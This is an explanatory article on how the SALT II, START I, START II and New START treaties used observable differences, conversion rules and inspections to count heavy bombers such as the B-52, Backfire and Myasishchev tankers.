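# Functionally related observable differences and the conversion of heavy bombers

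## Why treaties needed to see what a bomber could carry

A functionally related observable difference (FROD) is a visible feature of an aircraft that shows whether it can perform a given mission, because the mission depends on that feature. American and Soviet negotiators wrote the term into SALT II, a 1979 treaty that limited heavy bombers, the long-range aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons from one country to the other. Some aircraft then in service had the airframe of a heavy bomber but did other work, such as refuelling. A government could leave such an aircraft out of the count if it had a FROD, which the other government could check.

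Later treaties had to deal with a harder case, in which a country wanted to keep flying bombers that had carried nuclear weapons but arm them with conventional ones. The United States converted B-1B and B-52H bombers for this purpose, and Russia objected to its methods.

### The treaties

| Treaty | Signed | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II | 1979 | Never ratified; the United States stopped observing it as policy in 1986 |
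| START I | 1991 | In force from 1994 to 2009 |
| START II | 1993 | Never in force |
| New START | 2010 | In force from 2011 to 5 February 2026 |

The second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced SALT II. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on the treaty, and the Senate never approved it. Each government said it would keep to the terms as long as the other did. President Reagan, who accused the Soviet Union of violations, gave up that policy in May 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history of the treaty.

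The two Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties and New START followed. START I allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. New START lowered these limits to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019). When New START expired, it was the last arms treaty between the two countries, Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty’s End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026) reported.

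### The counting problem

These limits are all numerical, so the parties needed rules for what to count. New START counted every warhead on a deployed long-range ballistic missile, whether nuclear or conventional. Neither side lost much, because neither had more than a marginal interest in putting conventional warheads on such missiles. Heavy bombers, by contrast, routinely fly conventional missions, and many are dual-capable, meaning the same aircraft can deliver nuclear or conventional weapons.

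A single B-52 can carry up to 20 air-launched cruise missiles (winged, self-propelled missiles released from an aircraft) in its bomb bay and on its wings, according to Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota. Its load at any moment depends on orders. From 1968 to 1991, American bombers stood at the ends of runways loaded with nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The first Bush administration ended this alert in September 1991, and the weapons went into storage. The order did not require changes to the aircraft, and ground crews could reload them. Hundreds of nuclear weapons remain at the American bomber bases, where crews could load them within days or weeks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, written when New START expired.

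A satellite photograph of an empty bomber is therefore poor evidence of what it will carry next month. Nor does a photograph of a nuclear-capable bomber prove that it is carrying a nuclear weapon. The Nautilus Institute (2024) argued that when American bombers visit allied countries, a nuclear-capable aircraft is necessary but not sufficient for bringing in long-range nuclear weapons.

Neither air force keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so counting only the weapons on board would have given every bomber a count of zero. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* gives this as the reason the parties instead assigned a fixed number, one warhead, to each deployed nuclear bomber. The negotiators deliberately chose a low number because they regarded bombers as stabilising, since their slowness makes them poor weapons for a surprise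 first strike.

Under START I, an American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads and a Soviet one as 8, about half of what each could carry. A heavy bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one, although it might carry 16 or more. Twenty B-52s with room for 20 cruise missiles each could deliver 400 warheads, but they counted as 200 under START I and 20 under New START. A count of the weapons actually on board would have been zero. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no counting rules, so each government chose its own method. The United States counted the bomber weapons stored near its aircraft, and Russia counted no bomber weapons.

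When every nuclear bomber adds a fixed number to a country's total, however it is used, it matters a great deal which aircraft are classed as nuclear bombers. The treaties generally classified aircraft by type, so if one aircraft of a type met the definition of a heavy bomber, all of them did. This was prudent, because otherwise a government could have declared half of an identical fleet harmless. But it also meant that aircraft no longer used for nuclear missions could still count. The Congressional Research Service notes that the B-1 continued to count under START I after the US Air Force had stopped arming it with nuclear weapons, because the United States had not put it through the treaty's conversion procedure. To remove an aircraft from the count, a country had to show that the aircraft itself had changed.

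### Satellites and inspectors

National technical means (NTM) are a state's own monitoring systems, chiefly satellites, which it uses to check compliance with a treaty without entering the other side's territory. SALT II relied on NTM alone for verification. The parties to SALT II and New START promised not to interfere with each other's NTM or use concealment that would impede verification.

Despite this promise, a party to New START could still keep a bomber in an environmental shelter, and it did not have to bring a converted bomber outdoors so that the other side's satellites could compare it with an unconverted one. Even when a bomber is outdoors, a satellite can photograph only its exterior, and much of what makes a bomber nuclear-capable is inside.

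On-site inspection fills part of that gap. START I and New START let each party send inspectors to the other's bases. Under New START, a party could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten could be at operating bases, where the team could choose one missile or three bombers to examine. The treaty also provided for exhibitions, in which a party showed the other's inspectors the first converted aircraft of a type so they knew what to look for on the rest.

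### Conversion and elimination

A party that wanted to lower its count of bombers had two main options. The first, elimination, made a bomber unusable. Under New START, the owner cut off a wing or the tail section, or cut the fuselage in two, and left the pieces in the open for 60 days. Satellites were enough to confirm the result.

Conversion modifies a bomber so that it can no longer employ nuclear weapons but can still fly conventional missions. This is much more attractive to an air force but much harder to verify. New START required the owner to ground the converted bomber at a viewing site and keep it available to inspectors for 30 days. The aircraft then returned to service, perhaps still looking very much like its nuclear counterparts.

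Under START I, an eliminated bomber was no longer subject to the treaty, while a converted one remained under the rules for converted items, according to the legal analysis *START I*. This is because nobody expects a bomber without a tail to return to service, but an owner could in principle restore the nuclear capability of an intact one. Later inspection teams could therefore look again for the features that inspectors saw at a New START exhibition, to check that nobody had undone the conversion.

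### Three kinds of evidence

One side can show the other that an aircraft has no bomb bay and no fittings for pylons, the structures that hold weapons under a wing or fuselage. Such an aircraft has nowhere to carry a bomb. Anyone with a clear view of its underside can see that these features are missing, and the owner cannot remove them without also giving up the ability to carry bombs. This difference is a FROD because the visible feature is tied to the aircraft's mission.

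Paint can mark a vehicle's status without changing what the vehicle can do. Under New START, a party eliminated a mobile missile launcher by cutting away the mechanism that raises the missile, which prevented a launch. It could then keep using the vehicle at a declared site, provided that it painted the vehicle in a colour or pattern that satellites could tell from that of a working launcher. On an aircraft, any outside feature that marks its status is called an externally observable difference, whether or not the mission depends on that feature.

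If mechanics rebuild the launcher inside a bomber's weapons bay so that it no longer accepts nuclear weapons, the aircraft will look the same in satellite images once the bay doors are closed, even though its mission may depend entirely on that launcher. Only an inspector who can look into the bay will find the difference.

The drafters of START I combined all of these in one definition. Two items were "distinguishable" if their functional and external differences, taken together, set them apart. The inspecting side looked for these differences first by satellite, then by inspection if it found the satellite evidence inconclusive. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, there always had to be a functional difference, since this was what made one item truly different from another. If the functional difference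 was internal, the owner also had to add an external one that was visible to inspectors, though not necessarily to satellites.

New START kept almost the same definition, so a party could comply by modifying the inside of the bay and adding a small mark outside that no satellite could pick out. This is reasonable as long as inspectors have access. SALT II, by contrast, required a FROD to be verifiable by national technical means.

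### Four questions to put to each case

A government can withdraw inspectors' access to its bases. The two sides suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, Moscow refused to let American inspectors return in August 2022, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. For almost six years before the treaty expired, therefore, neither side was checking the other's bombers for differences that only an inspector could see. Satellites continued to operate, and the American judgement that Russia may briefly have exceeded the warhead limit in 2024 rested on national technical means, the Federation of American Scientists notes.

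If a bomber's mission does not depend on an observable difference, that difference is only a label, and an owner can put a label on an aircraft that has lost no capability. Labels are still useful because they commit the owner to a definite claim about a particular aircraft. An inspector can test that claim, but needs evidence other than the label to do so.

A difference can affect equipment that nuclear weapons depend on without ruling out the aircraft's nuclear mission. On the B-52, cruise missiles carried on the wings depend on the attachments there, so removing those attachments is a functional change. But the bomb bay can carry cruise missiles too, so the aircraft would keep its nuclear mission with a smaller load. A difference is sufficient only if it removes every way the aircraft could deliver a nuclear weapon, or if the owner removes the remaining ways by some other means that the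 other side can check.

The elimination rules show how much the negotiators cared about the time and money it would take to undo a change to a bomber. The owner had to cut the aircraft at a place that was obviously not an assembly joint, presumably because a wing removed at a joint could be reattached there. New START also let a party stop counting a weapon that an accident had disabled beyond repair. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, this included damage that would be impractically expensive to repair.

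Conversions sit lower on that scale. The United States had closed four launch tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines to meet the limits of New START, which has since ended. In July 2025, Congress provided $62 million for work connected with reopening them. The Federation of American Scientists expects the reopening to take several months, if not years. The US Air Force says it is ready to restore nuclear capability to the whole B-52 fleet if ordered to, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Thirty of the 76 B-52Hs now carry only conventional weapons.

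## SALT II: telling bombers from tankers, patrol aircraft and missile carriers

SALT II named four current types of heavy bomber: the American B-52 and B-1, and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev, which Americans called the Bear and the Bison. A future type would also count as a heavy bomber if it could carry out a heavy bomber's mission at least as well as these four. So would any type of bomber equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres or for air-launched ballistic missiles.

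The term "functionally related observable differences" comes from the agreed statements and common understandings, a set of notes that Carter and Brezhnev signed with the treaty to settle what its articles meant. The articles themselves do not contain the term. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* reproduces the articles and the notes.

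The notes define bombers as airplanes of types "initially constructed to be equipped for bombs or missiles". This excluded the American KC-135 tanker, because Boeing had never built it to carry weapons, but included any Soviet tanker with a bomber's airframe, even if it now carried only fuel. Every aircraft of a listed type counted as a heavy bomber unless it had a FROD.

### The definition, part by part

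FRODs are "differences in the observable features of airplanes" that indicate whether the airplanes can perform a particular mission. A government therefore could not exempt a bomber by moving it to a training base or assigning it to a unit with no nuclear weapons.

The difference must also indicate whether the aircraft can perform the mission of a heavy bomber, a bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles, or a bomber equipped for air-launched ballistic missiles. The aircraft's current use is irrelevant, so a tanker with a working bomb bay would fail this test even if its crews had never loaded a bomb.

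The notes do not define the mission of a heavy bomber. They left the criteria for judging future types to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that handled questions about compliance. According to *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980), a working group in the American delegation tried to define "heavy bomber" in the spring of 1975, but the argument became so bitter that the head of the delegation ordered it to stop. Naming the current types made a general definition unnecessary for existing aircraft.

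Finally, a FROD had to be verifiable by national technical means, so a change inside a closed weapons bay could not qualify, and the feature had to be large enough to see. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), which two Ohio State University researchers wrote for a mock Senate hearing, says that the best American satellites of the time approached a resolution of six inches to a foot from 100 miles up, but that cloud and turbulence usually made it worse. The governments could help each other's satellites with what the notes call cooperative measures. An obvious one would be parking an aircraft in the open.

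The definition did not specify how long a difference had to last or how hard it had to be to undo. An aircraft qualified if its features showed that it could not currently perform the mission.

SALT II let each side equip up to 16 airplanes, which could include converted transports, to test long-range cruise missiles or air-launched ballistic missiles without counting them under the treaty's overall limit. In this one case, the FRODs had to be on the airplanes that could perform the mission, to distinguish them from airplanes of the same type that could not. Without FRODs, a few test aircraft would have raised doubts about whether a whole fleet of transports could carry missiles. The treaty otherwise banned converting transports and other non-bombers into missile carriers.

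### A lower standard for bombers that already counted

SALT II capped missile launchers and heavy bombers at a combined 2,400, which was to fall to 2,250 during 1981. Within that total, a second ceiling of 1,320 applied to launchers of missiles with several independently aimed warheads and to heavy bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles.

A B-52 counted towards the first ceiling, and one with cruise missiles also counted towards the second. The United States needed only an externally observable difference, not a FROD, to keep a B-52 out of the second count. The same applied to the other three named types.

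The notes do not explain the lower standard, but it makes sense. A B-52 that the Soviet Union misjudged would still be in the overall total as a heavy bomber, whereas the United States would miss a bomber altogether if it misjudged a fully exempt aircraft.

| What the owner claims | What the other side must be able to see |
|---|---|
| An aircraft of a heavy bomber type is not a heavy bomber | A FROD |
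| A B-52, B-1, Tupolev-95 or Myasishchev bomber is not equipped for long-range cruise missiles | An externally observable difference |
| A bomber of any other type is not equipped for long-range cruise missiles | A FROD |
| A cruise missile cannot fly more than 600 kilometres | Externally observable design features |
| A pilotless vehicle is unarmed | Externally observable design features |

Bombers in storage, under repair or in the middle of a conversion still counted toward the SALT II limits. A bomber being converted to another role could be removed from the count only under procedures based on FRODs, and the Standing Consultative Commission was to work out the details. A bomber newly converted to carry long-range cruise missiles entered the count when it left the workshop, which was when satellites could first see it. The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its existing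 practices for converting bombers, so conversion work could continue indoors.

### The Myasishchev tankers

The Soviet Union was using 31 Myasishchev airplanes as tankers when it signed the treaty. It promised that within six months of the treaty's entry into force, each airplane would have FRODs showing that it could not perform the mission of a heavy bomber.

This is the clearest use of functionally related observable differences in SALT II, because the Soviet Union agreed to alter particular aircraft. The notes do not specify the alteration. A permanently closed bomb bay would have fitted the definition if the closure was visible to satellites.

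Counting the 31 Soviet tankers as heavy bombers would have increased the declared bomber force by about a fifth. In June 1979 the Soviet Union declared 1,398 launchers of land-based missiles, 950 launchers on submarines and 156 heavy bombers, a total of 2,504. That was already 104 above the first ceiling and 254 above the one that would follow, so the Soviet Union would have had to scrap another weapon for each additional aircraft that counted as a heavy bomber.

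American critics worried that the Soviet Union could enlarge its bomber force by converting Bison tankers back into bombers. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978), published the year before the signing, states that the Soviet Union had converted 45 to 50 Bisons into tankers, well above the 31 in the treaty. Any tankers beyond those 31 would have counted as heavy bombers until they too had FRODs.

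A FROD would have addressed part of this worry, since mechanics would have had to undo a visible change before a tanker could fly as a bomber. The United States could not have inferred from it how many weeks' warning to expect. This was never tested, because the treaty did not enter into force and the six months never began.

### Patrol and reconnaissance Bears

The Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft, is a close relative of the Tupolev-95 bomber. The negotiators required FRODs on the tankers, but they agreed that Tupolev-142s "in their current configuration" were a different type of airplane and that the rule on FRODs did not apply to them.

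The exemption therefore depended on an agreed classification. The Soviet Union could keep improving the aircraft as an anti-submarine system. If it had turned one into a bomber, the exemption would have lapsed because the aircraft would no longer have been in the anti-submarine configuration. The notes do not list the features that defined that configuration, so American analysts would have had to decide for themselves which changes were anti-submarine improvements and which were not. Both governments seem to have seen the risk of extending this method, because they added that the decision set no precedent for other aircraft.

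The notes have no special clause for reconnaissance versions of the Tupolev-95, so these aircraft fell under the general rule that an airplane of the Tupolev-95 type was a heavy bomber unless it had FRODs showing that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. A reconnaissance aircraft with cameras in place of bombs would still have needed a difference that satellites could see.

### The Backfire

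The Tupolev-22M, which NATO named Backfire, was a supersonic bomber with wings that swept back in flight. Nobody doubted that it could carry nuclear weapons, but the two governments disagreed about how far. A FROD could not settle the disagreement, because FRODs distinguish one version of an aircraft from another and the dispute was about the standard version.

American sources first reported a prototype at Kazan in July 1970. Croker writes that analysts initially estimated its maximum range at 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles at subsonic speed, which would have made it an intercontinental bomber. The first version fell short of this. The second performed better. Its wingspan was nearly twelve feet greater, and it lacked the bulky wheel housings that had slowed the first.

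Analysts could see these changes and infer something about range from them, but not enough to settle it. The Central Intelligence Agency's estimate was substantially lower than the Defense Intelligence Agency's. Government laboratories and aircraft manufacturers studied the question for several years and found that a Backfire could just about reach the United States without refuelling if it flew high, made a one-way trip and landed in a third country. The Heritage Foundation reported estimates from 3,500 to 6,000 miles.

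The spread is not surprising, because a bomber's range depends on its altitude, speed and load, and on whether it refuels in flight. Published photographs showed a refuelling probe on the Backfire. A probe shows that an aircraft can take on fuel, but not that tankers will be available. The US Defense Department also judged that the Soviet Union could extend the aircraft's range fairly quickly by adding fuel tanks, either externally or in the weapons bay. A satellite could not see a tank inside the bay when the doors were closed.

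In March 1975 the US delegation proposed the simplest solution, which was to count every Backfire. Brezhnev assured President Ford that July that the aircraft could not be used against the United States. In January 1976 Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, took two compromises to Moscow, but neither led to an agreement. One would have exempted the 120 Backfires already built and counted all later ones. The other would have capped the fleet at 275 until 1982.

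The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, kept recommending that Backfires count, because detailed analysis had found that they had an intercontinental capability. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought that the Soviet Union would never accept this, since it would have had to give up other weapons to make room. If the Backfire counted, the Soviet Union would also insist on counting American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory.

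In September 1977 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, proposed a letter of assurances instead. The following April Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, asked for a constant production rate, a ban on bases close to the United States and limits on training. Gromyko rejected parts of this. According to Croker, Vance went no further because he was not sure the United States could verify a ban on improving the aircraft's range or payload.

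Brezhnev handed Carter the final text in Vienna on 16 June 1979. In it the Soviet side called the Backfire a medium-range bomber and promised not to give it the ability to strike American territory, whether by increasing its radius of action or by refuelling it in flight. The Soviet side also promised not to raise the production rate, but the text did not include a number. Carter asked the Soviet side to confirm that the rate was 30 a year, and Gromyko refused to answer. After an argument that ran into the next day, Brezhnev confirmed it.

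The United States could check one of the two promises much more easily than the other. American satellites could watch the factories, and the Mershon Center paper argued that the United States would soon notice an increase in output. According to the paper, a change in range would be much harder to detect, since skilful camouflage could probably hide the change to the aircraft. Refuelling was harder to check than production but easier than range, because crews need practice to refuel in the air and the United States could monitor practice flights, partly by intercepting radio signals. The paper explained the production limit as compensation for the difficulty of checking range. At 30 a year, the Soviet Union could build about 195 more Backfires before the treaty's planned expiry at the end of 1985, which limited how much a mistake about range could matter.

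The assurances soon led to a dispute. In August 1979 the White House told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a significant improvement in the Backfire's range or payload would be inconsistent with them. The Soviet government replied that it was not bound by American interpretations of its statement. A FROD would at least have given the two sides a feature of the aircraft to examine.

### The wing-root fairings on the B-52G

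From 1982 the US Air Force equipped 98 B-52Gs with long-range cruise missiles, six on each of two pylons under the wings, according to the aviation history site AirVectors. SALT II required the United States to show which of its B-52s carried these missiles, so the Air Force also gave the 98 aircraft "strakelets", small extensions to the front edge of the wing where it meets the fuselage.

The missile mission did not depend on the strakelets. According to AirVectors, their purpose was recognition, and a missile that hangs from a pylon does not need a fairing at the wing root. They were externally observable differences, which was all the treaty required on a B-52. The pylons were much more closely connected with the mission, but ground crews can remove and refit them, which is presumably why the Air Force used a fixed part of the airframe as the mark.

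The 1979 declarations show how much the mark affected the count. The United States then had 1,046 launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads, which left room for 274 cruise missile bombers under the ceiling of 1,320. It declared 573 heavy bombers. The total would have been 1,619 if Soviet analysts had been entitled to count all of them as missile carriers, compared with 1,144 if only the 98 marked B-52Gs counted.

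The strakelets were fitted to B-52Gs that could carry long-range cruise missiles, so the United States was in effect declaring that a B-52G without them carried none. Soviet satellites could check that claim by looking for pylons or missiles, which were visible on the outside of the aircraft.

The Air Force later equipped all of its B-52Hs as well, each with 12 missiles on the pylons and eight on a rotating launcher in the bomb bay. The total of 20 was the most that SALT II allowed on any of the four named types. Once every B-52H was a missile carrier, there was no need to distinguish among them.

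The United States passed the ceiling of 1,320 in November 1986, when the 131st B-52 equipped for cruise missiles entered service. This followed from Reagan's decision in May to stop observing the SALT limits. By then the treaty would have expired even if the Senate had approved it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Reagan said he expected no appreciable growth in the number of American strategic weapons, and that the United States would not deploy more delivery vehicles or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union. The strakelets had made the B-52G missile carriers easier to count, but whether to stay under the ceiling was always a policy decision.

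### Cruise missiles and unarmed pilotless vehicles

Cruise missiles raised a similar problem, because one with a range of 500 kilometres can look much like one with a range of 2,500, and a reconnaissance drone can look much like either.

SALT II defined the range of a cruise missile as the greatest distance it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel. If one missile had flown more than 600 kilometres in a test, all missiles of that type counted as long-range. A shorter-range missile was exempt from the rules only if it was "distinguishable on the basis of externally observable design features" from the long-range types.

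Under the same wording, "unarmed, pilotless, guided vehicles" (the notes' term) were not cruise missiles if their externally observable design features set them apart. If either side tested or deployed one such vehicle to deliver a weapon, all vehicles of its type counted as weapon-delivery vehicles. Both governments promised not to convert unarmed vehicles into long-range cruise missiles, or the reverse. They also stated that they had no plans to fly unarmed vehicles with ranges above 600 kilometres from aircraft while the treaty lasted, and would give notice well in advance if this changed. Target drones were exempt from that last undertaking.

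This requirement is weaker than the one for FRODs, because the design features do not have to show what the vehicle can do. A drone with an unusual tail would satisfy the wording even if its nose had space for a warhead. The rule about types and the promise not to convert were meant to cover that possibility, and neither depends on what the vehicle looks like.

Nuclear and conventional cruise missiles could not be told apart by sight, as the Mershon Center paper conceded. The negotiators therefore made the treaty's definition of a cruise missile cover any weapon-delivery vehicle, whatever its warhead. Carter had at first wanted to exempt American conventional missiles from the restrictions. In November 1978 his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, raised the case of a Backfire carrying cruise missiles that the Soviet Union described as conventional. The United States would have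 had little reason to believe the description, and Carter agreed to include conventional missiles.

The range of cruise missiles remained hard to verify. A country can rely on a cruise missile without testing it at full range, so the tests that satellites and radars observed might not show how far it could fly.

### The Senate debate in 1979

Supporters of the treaty argued that American satellites were good at counting. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor the SALT II Treaty* (1979) supported this claim, finding that under Soviet practices at the time, the United States could monitor most of the counting provisions with high or high-moderate confidence. Limits on the qualities of weapons were far harder to monitor. The United States could monitor most of these with high to moderate confidence, but a few with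 only low confidence.

The committee did not grade bombers separately in its public findings, but its distinction helps explain the appeal of FRODs. Whether a particular Bison could drop a nuclear bomb is a question about quality. If all the tankers have a visible feature that rules out bombing, analysts can answer that question by counting the Bisons that lack the feature.

The Mershon Center paper used a calculation to argue that the United States could be confident of detecting a secret deployment. To deploy a new weapon secretly, the Soviet Union would have to hide its development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States had only an even chance of noticing each stage, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. This assumes that the four chances are independent, which is doubtful, since a government that had learned to hide one stage might well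 hide the next. The calculation is also much less useful for conversions, because a tanker that becomes a bomber again is an old aircraft at an existing base, and the work might take place entirely indoors.

Supporters' case also depended on what verification was meant to detect. Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, had withheld his support until intelligence officials briefed him, partly because the United States had just lost its monitoring stations in Iran. On 25 July he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that no militarily significant violation, meaning one large enough to affect the strategic balance, could escape detection (*The SALT II Treaty*, 1979). That standard leaves a fair amount of room for errors about bombers, since secretly rearming all 31 Bison tankers would have added about 1 per cent to the Soviet Union's declared total of 2,504. Five days later, *SALT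 Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* (Marsh, 1979), an article in *Aviation Week*, reported that senators' doubts were fading.

The case against relying on appearances drew on experience with SALT I. The United States thought it had obtained safeguards in that agreement against the replacement of light missiles with heavy ones, but the Soviet Union then fitted the much larger SS-19 missile into a slightly enlarged silo. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence cited this as a surprise that American intelligence should have tried harder to foresee. Aircraft present the same problem, because a modest external change may reveal little about what the owner can put inside. The committee expected the Soviet Union to exploit any ambiguity in SALT II fully, and warned that some changes in Soviet practice would make monitoring harder without breaking the treaty.

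Senator Henry Jackson, a prominent critic of the negotiations, had proposed avoiding such judgements. In a 1977 memo to the White House, he wrote that the Backfire should count "pure and simple". Under that approach, an aircraft counts because it could reach the United States, and nobody needs to find a feature that proves otherwise. This would have given the United States more certainty about the Backfire, but only if the Soviet Union had agreed, and by 1979 three American administrations had failed to get its agreement.

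The committee concluded that SALT II would, on balance, improve the American ability to monitor Soviet forces, because without the treaty the Soviet Union could conceal whatever it liked. Its condition was that the United States aggressively raise doubtful cases in the Standing Consultative Commission. Under SALT I, Soviet concealment had stopped spreading only after the United States pursued the matter there, and the committee expected the Commission to be needed even more under SALT II.

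## How START, START II and New START let a bomber change category

Under SALT II, a converted bomber could stop counting toward the treaty's limits, but the two governments left the conversion procedures for a joint commission to write. The negotiators of START I put the procedures in the treaty itself. START II and New START made it easier to move a bomber from a nuclear to a conventional role, and both relied less on physical changes agreed in advance.

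### Heavy bombers under START I

START I defined a heavy bomber by range and armament. Under the treaty's annex of definitions, the U.S. Department of State's *Terms and Their Definitions*, all bombers of a type were heavy bombers if any one of them had a range above 8,000 kilometres or was equipped for nuclear cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. The treaty defined an aircraft's range as the distance it could fly without refuelling, with full tanks and 7,500 kilograms of weapons on board. SALT II had specified none of these conditions, which left plenty of room for the dispute over the Backfire.

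Satellites can measure a bomber's size but not its range, so START I presumed that a bomber was heavy if its "integrated planform area", roughly the area of its outline from above, was more than 310 square metres. An owner who disagreed had the burden of proof, as the only party with full knowledge of the aircraft, and had to satisfy the other side with evidence in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the body that handled questions about the treaty.

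The treaty listed the existing types of heavy bomber as the American B-52, B-1 and B-2 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Tupolev-160. It divided heavy bombers into five categories, each with its own counting and basing rules. The table below is based on the treaty's articles in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*.

| Category | Warheads counted for each bomber | Other restrictions |
|---|---|---|
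| Equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles | 10 for the first 150 American bombers, 8 for the first 180 Soviet ones, and the number actually equipped for beyond that | None on numbers beyond the overall limits |
| Equipped for other nuclear weapons | 1 | Bases at least 100 km from stores of long-range nuclear cruise missiles |
| Equipped for non-nuclear weapons | 0 | Shared cap of 75; bases at least 100 km from stores of any bomber nuclear weapons |
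| Training | 0 | Shared cap of 75; training facilities only, with the same 100 km rule |
| Test | 0 | No more than 20; flight test centres and production plants only |

A heavy bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as a nuclear bomber unless it belonged to the non-nuclear, training or test category. The US Air Force therefore gained nothing under the treaty when it merely stopped giving the B-1 nuclear missions.

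START I also had a rule for tankers, reconnaissance aircraft and jamming aircraft with heavy bomber airframes, which had caused much trouble in SALT II. Such an aircraft could be a "former heavy bomber", outside the five categories, if it was not equipped for any air-to-surface weapons and met the treaty's standard for conversion. The two governments therefore no longer needed a separate promise about each fleet of tankers.

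The cap of 75 covered non-nuclear bombers, training bombers and former heavy bombers together. A country with 40 former heavy bombers used as tankers and 20 training bombers could therefore have no more than 15 non-nuclear bombers. The articles do not give a reason for the cap, but it limited what a government could gain by secretly rearming converted aircraft. Seventy-five B-52s with 20 cruise missiles each could carry 1,500 missiles, equal to a quarter of the warheads that START I allowed.

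Only "non-modern" heavy bombers, those of a type that had first arrived at an air base more than ten years earlier, could enter the non-nuclear category. A government therefore could not build a new bomber, declare it conventional and keep it out of the count from the start.

Under the treaty, if a type of long-range air-launched cruise missile had first flown from a heavy bomber by the end of 1988, all missiles of that type counted as nuclear, whatever their warheads. A later type could count as conventional only if it carried no nuclear warhead and was distinguishable from the nuclear types. SALT II had made no exception for conventional missiles, but an owner could now obtain one for future missiles by designing them to be distinguishable from nuclear ones.

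### The meaning of "distinguishable"

If one bomber of a type was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, START I treated every bomber of that type as equipped for them, unless a bomber lacked that equipment and could be distinguished from those that had it. Within each type, the treaty required five categories to be distinguishable from one another: bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, bombers equipped for other nuclear weapons, non-nuclear bombers, training bombers and former heavy bombers.

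The definition combined functional and external differences. Inspectors had to examine the bomber if, in "the opinion of the inspecting Party", the satellite evidence was inconclusive, so the owner could not insist that the photographs were clear enough.

An agreed statement let the country that owned a bomber choose its distinguishing features, according to the American analysis of the definitions, published by the Federation of American Scientists. The analysis describes an implicit obligation to choose "meaningful" features, though the definition does not contain that word. A government that found the features inadequate could raise the matter in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, but it would need the owner's agreement to change anything.

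Unlike a FROD, a functional difference under START I could be inside a weapons bay. Under SALT II, an analyst with an ambiguous photograph could only ask questions, but START I in exchange allowed inspectors to examine the bombers in person.

### Converting a bomber under START I

START I's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination* required changes to a bomber's weapons bays and to its external attachment joints, the points on the airframe that held weapons or their pylons. How much the owner had to change depended on the bomber's new status.

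| New status | What the bays and joints could no longer carry |
|---|---|
| Nuclear bomber without long-range cruise missiles | Long-range nuclear cruise missiles |
| Non-nuclear bomber | Any nuclear weapons |
| Training bomber or former heavy bomber | Any air-to-surface weapons |

The owner had to modify the bays and either modify or remove the joints. The protocol requires modified bays and joints to be "incapable of carrying" the weapons in question, but lets the owner decide how to achieve this.

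Making a tanker unable to carry nuclear weapons is fairly easy. It does not need to carry any weapons, so its owner can seal the bay and remove every weapon attachment joint. A conventional bomber is much harder to modify, because its bays and joints still have to hold heavy bombs and missiles. A conventional weapon can be about the same size and weight as a nuclear one, so a bay that can hold one can often hold the other. The modification then has to change something more specific than the bay's size or strength, such as a fitting that only the nuclear weapon uses, and an inspector has to be able to recognise the change.

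The owner could do the work only at a declared conversion or elimination facility. Afterwards the crew could not fly the aircraft away. They had to move it straight to a viewing site at the facility, where the other side had 20 days to inspect it. If inspectors came, their team leader and a member of the host country's escort signed a factual report. The bomber joined its new category when the inspection ended, or after the 20 days if nobody came.

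By contrast, when an owner added capability by equipping a bomber for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, the bomber counted as a missile carrier as soon as it left the workshop. Reductions therefore counted only after the other side had had a chance to check them, while increases counted immediately. This makes sense if the main worry is that a country will have more weapons than it has declared.

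The 100-kilometre rule gave some further protection. If a converted bomber regained the ability to carry nuclear weapons, its crew would still have to fly to a store or have the weapons brought to them. The other party could look for such movements by satellite, without seeing inside the aircraft.

### START II: a conventional role without conversion

START II, signed in January 1993, would have let each side "reorient" up to 100 heavy bombers to a conventional role without modifying their bays or joints, provided the bombers had never counted under START I as carriers of long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The U.S. Senate's *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993) explains that this condition applied to individual aircraft, so the United States could reorient ordinary B-1s even though it had tested such missiles on a few others.

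Since a reoriented bomber kept its bays, joints and equipment, START II put the restrictions on how its owner used it:

- The owner had to base it separately from bombers with a nuclear role, and at least 100 kilometres from any store of nuclear weapons for bombers.
- It could not take part in nuclear missions or exercises, and its crews could not train for them.
- It needed a difference, visible to satellites and to inspectors, from bombers of the same type and variant that still had a nuclear role.

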